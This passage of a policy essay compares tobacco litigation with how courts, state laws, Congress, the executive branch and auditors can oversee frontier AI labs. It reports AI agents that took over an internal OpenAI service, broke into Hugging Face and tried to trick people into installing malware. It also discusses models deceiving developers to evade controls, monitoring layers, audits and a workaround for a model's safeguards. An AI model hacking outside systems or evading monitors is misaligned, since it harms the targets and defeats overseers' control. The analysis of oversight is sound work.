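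For most of that time the cigarette companies won every case, often by outspending the plaintiffs. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who died of lung cancer. These were the first damages awarded against a cigarette maker. An appeals court overturned the award, and the family dropped the suit in 1992, nine years after it began.

In 1994, a paralegal leaked thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's files, and states began suing to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. States could afford long lawsuits, and the leak helped their lawyers work out what to ask for. Minnesota obtained more than 30 million pages, including some 39,000 documents that the tobacco companies had tried to withhold as privileged. Its settlement in May 1998 opened the files to the public. That November, 46 other states settled for $206 billion over 25 years, in an agreement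 that also restricted advertising and put documents online.

So a settlement can still make the evidence public if the plaintiff has a reason to insist on it. An attorney general can refuse to settle without the files, while a bereaved family may need money and an end to the case. But the documents came out 44 years after the first suits, and smoking was then killing about 400,000 Americans a year. A later federal suit, filed in 1999, led to a 2006 ruling that the companies had committed fraud, but they didn't start publishing the court-ordered corrections until 2017.

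The states have moved much faster on AI. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure, and Bonta sued within four months of it. He had a clear event to sue over, whereas researchers needed years of statistics to link cigarettes to cancer. But the comparison overstates how quickly courts can act, because Hugging Face caught and announced the attack. A mistake that stays inside a lab, as the tobacco memos stayed inside Brown & Williamson, could still take a very long time to reach a judge.

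### Dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet

Many of the decisions that worry AI safety researchers create a risk without injuring anybody, at least at first. The Supreme Court considered this kind of risk in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and had sent 1,853 of their files to businesses. The Court held that the other 6,332 people couldn't claim damages in federal court, because nobody outside the company had seen their files and a risk that never materialised wasn't a concrete injury.

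By the same reasoning, if a lab ran a 1% risk of catastrophe and none happened, nobody could collect damages for having been exposed to the risk. A person can sometimes get an injunction against an imminent and substantial danger, but she has to show that it threatens her in particular, which secrecy makes harder. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a secret surveillance programme, and the Supreme Court threw out their case because they couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Only the government knew whom it was watching, and somebody who fears a lab's internal deployment similarly lacks the information she needs to show that it threatens her.

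If the lab in the earlier example switches off its promised monitor and the model does no visible damage, no customer has a claim. The engineer who reports it can sue if the lab fires her for it, and shareholders might sue if the lab misled them and the share price fell, but neither suit would be about the monitor itself. California's attorney general could sue over the shutdown under SB 53, but would have to be told about it first.

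Bonta's case may show whether a state can do more. He argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conditions that endanger a whole community, whether or not a particular person was injured. Some of the 80 incidents presumably hurt nobody outside the company. If the judge lets Bonta's lawyers examine those incidents along with the attack on Hugging Face, a court will examine a frontier lab's near misses for the first time.

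## What legislatures have required and what they have failed to pass

Courts mostly act after an injury, but a legislature can make labs report a danger before it hurts anyone. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws for frontier models. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, although some bills before it would go much further than the state laws.

### What the enacted laws require

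California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act starts a year later, and New York has already rewritten it to follow California's text closely. Both cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and both put their main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, whatever the developer earns. Researchers commonly estimate the figure as

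operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

so a model with 500 billion parameters that learned from 20 trillion pieces of text would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵. It would fall under the EU's strictest rules but neither state's.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What labs publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of training data, and sometimes short versions of safety documents |
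| What only the authority sees | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks of internal use | Much the same | Technical documentation, full safety frameworks and model reports |
| What labs may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that affect security or public safety | Much the same | Trade secrets and other confidential material |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
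| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's deadlines and model reports come from a code of practice that labs can sign to show they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A lab that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the act in some other way.

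Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, and Anthropic supported all three. He says such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that lawmakers can later write narrower rules with better evidence.

SB 53 comes fairly close to passing Thompson's test for legitimate secrets. A lab that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and must keep the full version for five years. But a reader who thinks a redaction is excessive has no way to appeal it. The lab can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the lab in the earlier example dropped the monitor it had promised, the public might not find out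 for a month.

California's SB 53 is unusual in covering models that only a lab's staff use. A large developer's framework must address the risk that such a model will evade oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Citizens can't obtain these summaries through the state's open-records law, and the office can't do much to check them because the law gives it no right to inspect the model or the logs.

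The EU's act mainly applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face would largely have fallen outside it. For models on the market, the European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. California and New York gave their regulators none of these powers.

OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. If they had classed this as a critical incident that day, New York's rule would have required a report by 8 July, three days before agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems. California's would have required one by 20 July, nine days after the break-in. But staff might not have classed it that way. The closest category in California's SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and it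 applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether it did for much longer than the 15 days California allows for a report.

The penalties differ even more. For a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion (an invented figure), the maximum for one violation is $1 million (0.002% of revenue) in California and $1.5 billion (3%) in the EU. No fine under any of these laws appears to be public yet. Bonta's suit against OpenAI seeks the much smaller penalties in California's older unfair-competition law.

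After the summer's break-ins, legislators who had written the state laws wanted more than transparency. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026) cited agents that had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. A day later, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, 2026) asked the leading companies to pace development under an agreement that outsiders could verify. The legislators had to ask because their laws require labs to describe risks but don't let a state slow them down.

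### What Congress can find out

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses on almost any subject that Congress could legislate on, without showing an injury or a plausible legal claim. A company can't refuse just because its files contain trade secrets, and members may make what they learn public. If a company defies a subpoena, the committee has to go to court itself or ask the Justice Department to prosecute, and either can take years. The majority party controls most subpoenas, so the minority can usually only request documents and testimony.

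Senators often start by writing to companies. Sen. Mark Warner, for example, asked six AI companies about their work for the Defense Department, including what internal controls they had in case the department misused their technology (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Companies can answer such letters vaguely or not at all.

Members can press executives for answers at hearings, but they have little time and many concerns. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable with AI executives, according to an article that Rep. Min's office republished, one member raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effects on the climate. These are legitimate subjects, but a session that covers them all is unlikely to establish why a lab's staff let a particular test continue.

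Congress can press companies harder when it chooses to. In the first week of December 2026, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China. He said he hadn't known about it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that subpoenas for Nvidia's board look likely, and they expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Committees could use the same powers to question a frontier lab's executives under oath about the unreleased models in November's Axios story.

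### One senator's objection

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would mandate safety reviews. He asked for unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Warner's office said Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections on 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate.

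Nobody counted votes, so the objection doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill. Cruz doesn't necessarily oppose every AI rule, since earlier in September he was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Senate draft from that month would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the morning of the 29th, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

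On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson joined Huang, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). House committees had cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

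A committee can also stop a bill by doing nothing. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department evaluate advanced models. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office, says developers would have had to submit information before deploying a system. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fines for refusing at $1 million a day or more, and lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Hawley tried a different approach a year later, when he used a hearing on 30 September to promote a coming bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

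### Who could see inside a lab, and who could stop a model

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts. None is law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The bills differ on who does the testing and how early it starts.

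| Proposal | Who sees inside | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the lab, before internal or public deployment | The Commerce Secretary, who can also issue emergency halting orders |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |
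| Secure AI Act (Warner) | The National Security Agency | Nobody |
| Amodei's first proposal | A government agency or licensed private testers | The government, for four kinds of risk |

Warner proposed the Secure AI Act in July. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it would force developers to give the government access to their most capable models. The head of the National Security Agency would share guidance that developers wouldn't have to follow. The bill would considerably improve the detection of problems, but a developer could still release a model without government approval and without fixing the problems that tests found.

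Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly cover the decisions that outsiders find hardest to see. Testing under the bill would begin before a lab used a model internally. The bill would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Enforcing such a limit would require knowing what a lab was doing between releases, so the bill has good reason to put evaluators inside labs.

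The bill's main weakness is timing. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it passed. By comparison, OpenAI's agents went from the first sighting to the Hugging Face break-in in about 46 days. During the 18 months, an official could use the emergency power but would have to learn of the danger from someone else.

### What the labs have proposed

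Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency was right when nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take, but is no longer enough. He wants the government to regulate frontier models as it regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism.

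Anthropic has reason to worry about favouritism. According to Warner's office, the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Defense Department use its models without restrictions. An official with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against a company he dislikes. People who want officials to have that power should probably also want the limits Amodei proposes on it, even if they distrust his motives.

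The plan concentrated on deployment, so it did little about research inside a lab. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a law that would make labs assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and take in embedded evaluators. The law would also slow frontier development overall and set limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. He still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The SAFE AI Act would require something close to his combination of embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development.

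OpenAI has also shifted its position. In its June blueprint, it called on Congress to override state laws on frontier risks and proposed no power for CAISI to block a release. In September, according to IAPP, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements while supporting some state legislation.

A lab risks little by calling for regulation when Congress seems unlikely to pass any. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (April 2026) observes that companies can propose sweeping policies, watch them fail, and still claim that they warned Washington. The suspicion is fair, but a lab's conduct on a particular bill would be better evidence of its sincerity than its essays. A lab is presumably sincere if it keeps backing the bill after committees add burdens it didn't ask for, and probably insincere if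 it supports regulation in general but objects to the details of each bill.

### Why public concern hasn't become federal law

In October 2026, 64% of US adults told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. But wanting guardrails doesn't commit anyone to a particular bill, because someone who would be satisfied with labels on AI images and someone who wants to ban superintelligence can both say they want them.

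Congress is struggling to keep up with AI, and some people blame ignorance for its failure to pass laws. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The law firm Steptoe's (2026) selective list of federal AI legislation included only one enacted law as of August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which targets intimate images published without consent, including fake ones. Legislators can understand that harm without knowing how a model works. But ignorance doesn't explain why detailed bills stall after they are written. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

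Lobbying does more to explain why Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) describes lobbyists shifting their attention from the White House to Congress in March, after the administration released its framework. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It soon announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side. The industry also got much of what it wanted in New York. The bill first passed there would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The final law dropped the ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million. Still,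 New York did pass a law, so industry pressure can't be the whole explanation for why Congress hasn't.

Competition with China gives opponents a more principled argument. If American rules slow American labs, a Chinese lab may take the lead, and people who accept the free-inquiry argument have reason to regret that. Warner answered in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country can improve safety without losing the race. Whether he is right depends on the rule. A lab that waits a month for a test can continue its research in the meantime, and reporting incidents takes even less time. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow slows the research itself, so the China argument is much stronger against the SAFE AI Act's limits than against SB 53.

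Federal and state politicians have also fought over who should write the rules. In 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Andrews recounts that a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn to limit the ban to five years had just collapsed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a later draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about advanced AI.

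Companies reasonably object to complying with fifty different laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have addressed this by setting uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Safety groups fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies urged senators to set binding standards and let states go beyond them. All three December bills leave stronger state laws alone, as these groups wanted, but this may lose Republican votes. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking.

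People also disagree about the burdens of regulation. Amodei grants, crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 would have run a high risk of creating pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Opponents can say the same about laws written now. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the Great American AI Act, which would have licensed private auditors and fined developers $1 million per violation. Audits take engineers away from fixing problems, and they give more people access to a lab's secrets, which gives spies more targets. Agencies also seldom give up powers. The summer's break-ins weaken the claim that the danger is too vague to regulate, but they don't show which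 rule would have prevented them.

Comparing Congress with the states helps sort out these explanations. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois faced the same technology and many of the same lobbyists, and they passed laws, though Democrats controlled all three state governments. In Congress, a bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found members divided even within their own parties. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as opposed to regulation, which makes passing a law harder still. The new majority can issue subpoenas in January without his signature, but it would need two-thirds of both chambers to pass a law over his veto.

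## What the executive branch sees and keeps confidential

While Congress argued over bills, the Trump administration obtained early access to frontier models without a new law. By May 2026, five leading AI companies had agreed to let federal testers examine their models before release. In June, officials twice restricted who could use a new model. The public has still not seen the rules those officials follow.

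### Access without a law

Federal testing of frontier models began under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order led to an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Labs sign these agreements voluntarily. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, an odd description for an independent evaluator.

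The executive order of 2 June that Stanger describes appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up the National Security Agency's classified process for picking "covered frontier models" by how well they can hack, and to design the voluntary framework for reviewing them. Under the framework, a developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence.

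The order leaves two large gaps. Only hacking ability makes a model "covered", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could automate AI research might escape review. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, so a lab has no obvious occasion to hand over a model it will use only internally.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to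 Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the administration's secrecy.

Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specific details of the danger. Officials had described to the company a way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic thought the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that the US government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch. An official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026).

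The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a 2018 export-control law and on a regulation meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence. But Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely doesn't count as exporting it. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the department had no such power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Commerce withdrew it within weeks, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

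Citing security, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In practice, OpenAI sent names and officials responded, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

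| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | No access for foreign nationals | Access only for customers they had cleared |
| Authority | Export-control law, in a new reading | None cited |
| Who had access in the meantime | From 26 June, about 100 companies and agencies (Mythos only) | About 20 organisations, which OpenAI didn't name |
| How the public found out | Anthropic announced the order | The press reported the request, then OpenAI confirmed it |
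| End of the restriction | 30 June, after 18 days | 9 July, after 13 days |

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives the numbers of approved users. In Anthropic's case, the public learned the official reason only when Reuters obtained Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*).

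In OpenAI's case, the White House denied that it had made a decision. After a source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had a green light following tests by CAISI, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) carries both accounts). The official's statement may be literally true, since OpenAI could probably have refused the government's request. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two models in one evening, reportedly after turning down a similar request, so refusing would have been risky.

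These episodes partly contradict the claim by Rosenbacke and colleagues that outsiders can warn a lab but can't stop it. The Commerce Secretary stopped a release and, for two weeks, barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, which restricted the lab's internal deployment. No court or legislature has acted on a frontier lab nearly as fast. It is still unclear whether the Secretary had the legal power to impose these restrictions.

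The government had more power over the labs than knowledge of what happened inside them. CAISI was testing GPT-5.6 in late June and early July, while OpenAI's staff were dealing with the alarms that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, two days before agents running partly on it broke into Hugging Face. CAISI's testers probably didn't know about the alarms, because they had access to the model but not to OpenAI's security alerts.

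### The seven-page framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and kept it private. Protect Democracy quotes a White House official as saying that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Semafor, officials briefed a handful of invited firms and told them the administration would not publish the framework. Other companies worried that firms that weren't briefed wouldn't volunteer for reviews they knew so little about.

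In September more than 25 organisations wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* notes that the signatories rarely agree on technology policy. They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and Free Press on the left. They argued that secrecy would entrench the most powerful labs, because companies that know what reviewers look for can build their models accordingly, while smaller and open-source developers have to guess.

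Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had already asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did have to supply an index describing what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

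- a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- 28 messages to AI labs identifying the trusted partners cleared to use a model early
- a draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework

So the public can't read the rules, the list of companies with privileged access, or the administration's explanation of why any of this is legal. One of the exemptions the government claims for withholding the framework covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark. Either the framework was classified after August, or parts of it were classified all along and the official spoke imprecisely. A judge could settle this, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

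Congress also had reason to want these records. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share software flaws that AI helped find. A senior official admitted that the clearinghouse depended on legal protections due to expire on 30 September. Protect Democracy pointed out that Congress had to decide whether to extend those protections without having seen the terms on which companies took part.

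### A pact without a penalty

The administration's next step was public. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump posted the text online. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

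1. Controls inside the company that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

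This design is sensible and covers training as well as release, but every report goes to the company's own directors. The companies did not agree to tell the government or the public what the auditors find, and they face no penalty for ignoring the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

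Basu also notes that, on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have acted on those warnings if it had received them, but outsiders would still have learned of them from a newspaper.

### The testing centre stops publishing

By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of CAISSI's senior officials would move to the White House, and that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said that CAISSI's staff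 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Some people told the AP that the change could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs both, since it has $10 million a year and no permanent director. One director lasted days in April, and his replacement lasted a few months. Critics fear that the White House could weaken or withhold a finding that embarrassed a favoured company. Few people would be able to tell, because the centre had already stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

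Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about eight times the budget, shows that a government tester can publish a lot. In May 2024 it released results for five models without naming them. Later that year it and its American counterpart published joint reports that named the models tested, a version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1, and included results on hacking and biology. In December 2025 the institute described trends across more than 30 models it had tested. It also gives away software for running such tests but keeps the details of the most sensitive tests private.

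From anonymous results, readers can tell how fast dangerous abilities are growing, but not which lab to question about them. The reports that named the lab were more useful for holding it to account, although they came out after the models did. Like CAISI, the British institute depends on the labs' cooperation and can't block a release, but it does give critics some evidence written outside the labs.

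### Whether the secrecy is justified

Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret. Attackers could use them to learn what reviewers don't check, and a lab that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The Next Web considers this the best argument available to the administration, though the White House hadn't made it publicly by September. But it doesn't justify keeping most of the framework secret. The government could say who conducts a review, how long it takes and how a company can object, while still keeping the test questions confidential.

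Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. A lab that cooperates voluntarily could stop if the press kept reporting its weaknesses, and the government says the lists of trusted partners derive from confidential customer lists. These are fair reasons to withhold some of the 28 messages, but not a framework that officials drew up themselves. The joint reports of 2024 also count against the argument, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the American centre after it published results that named their models.

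One argument against secrecy is that it can hide arbitrary decisions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) observed that, without a public explanation for the June directive, some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February. The directive may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. But the suspicion was reasonable, and in August a federal judge called the government's actions in that dispute "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon because it knew what the Pentagon had done, but a small developer that never makes the list of trusted partners may not know what standard it failed to meet.

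Secrecy also hides the government's own mistakes from voters. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, the June directive cut off hundreds of millions of people for very little gain. If officials knew of a worse danger, they may have been right to act and wrong to lift the controls after 18 days. Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026), but voters can't judge from that whether he did well. They know far more about the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI and METR published long reports on it within about six weeks.

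Thompson's test is whether the rules for keeping a secret are themselves public. The classified hacking benchmarks do fairly well on it, because a published order states that they are secret and who decides how to apply them. The framework does much worse, even though an official had implied it was unclassified. Officials announced the decision to withhold it at a private meeting, and the White House didn't answer when Semafor asked why. The handling of GPT-5.6 does worst, because there were no published criteria and the White House denied that there was any approval to explain. The refusal of 30 October was an improvement, because a lawsuit forced the government to list the records, state its legal grounds and face a judge who can overrule it.

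## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and say

Private evaluators tell the public more than government testers do. METR, the non-profit that studied the Hugging Face break-in, has probably seen more of the frontier labs' internal work in 2026 than any legislator or judge, and it publishes long reports on its findings. But METR works by invitation, and the lab decides what evaluators can see and usually has some say over what they publish.

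### From customer to colleague

Evaluators get four main kinds of access, listed here from shallowest to deepest.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a released model | Faults that anyone can reproduce | How the lab trained the model, and models it keeps to itself |
| Early access | Dangerous abilities, while the lab can still delay the release | Changes made after the test, and models the lab won't release |
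| Internal documents and data | Results for unreleased models, incident logs, who approved what | Whatever staff didn't write down or the lab didn't hand over |
| Embedded staff | Differences between what the documents describe and what people do | Areas the lab puts off limits, and anything staff hide |

Suppose again that a lab quietly switches off a monitor it had promised to run on its internal agents. Customers won't notice, and neither will someone who tests the next model before its launch. A reviewer could spot the gap in the monitor's logs if the lab shared them with her. An evaluator working in the lab's offices could check the monitor herself or hear about it from an engineer.

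*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that defined an audit by its access to non-public information, recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a model can pass every test even when the company is careless. Auditors would review training processes, governance records and how the lab divides its computing power, and they would interview staff.

The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the first, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and assess the company as a whole. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the lab, but the paper concedes that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. So even a favourable audit today partly assumes that the lab is honest.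 (The paper's contributors include three METR staff and others whose organisations could win work from more auditing, though this weakness in current audits is hardly something they would want to invent.)

It also proposes that an audit's conclusions expire when the facts behind them change. Labs update their models and safeguards constantly, so a reassuring report can go out of date within weeks.

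### What access buys

Auditors usually ask for more access to the model, and labs usually resist. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether more access is always worth demanding. On three tasks, they varied how far a simulated auditor could see inside a model, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. The auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, which they trained to reach a verdict from the information it had.

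In the first, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 15 points. More queries and computing power helped more here than a view inside the model. Ordinary statistics suggests why queries matter. An auditor who simply counts approvals in each group has a typical error of about

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

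for n queries per group when approval rates are near a half. With 50 queries per group the error is about 10 points, which would nearly swamp the gap, and with 5,000 it is about 1 point.

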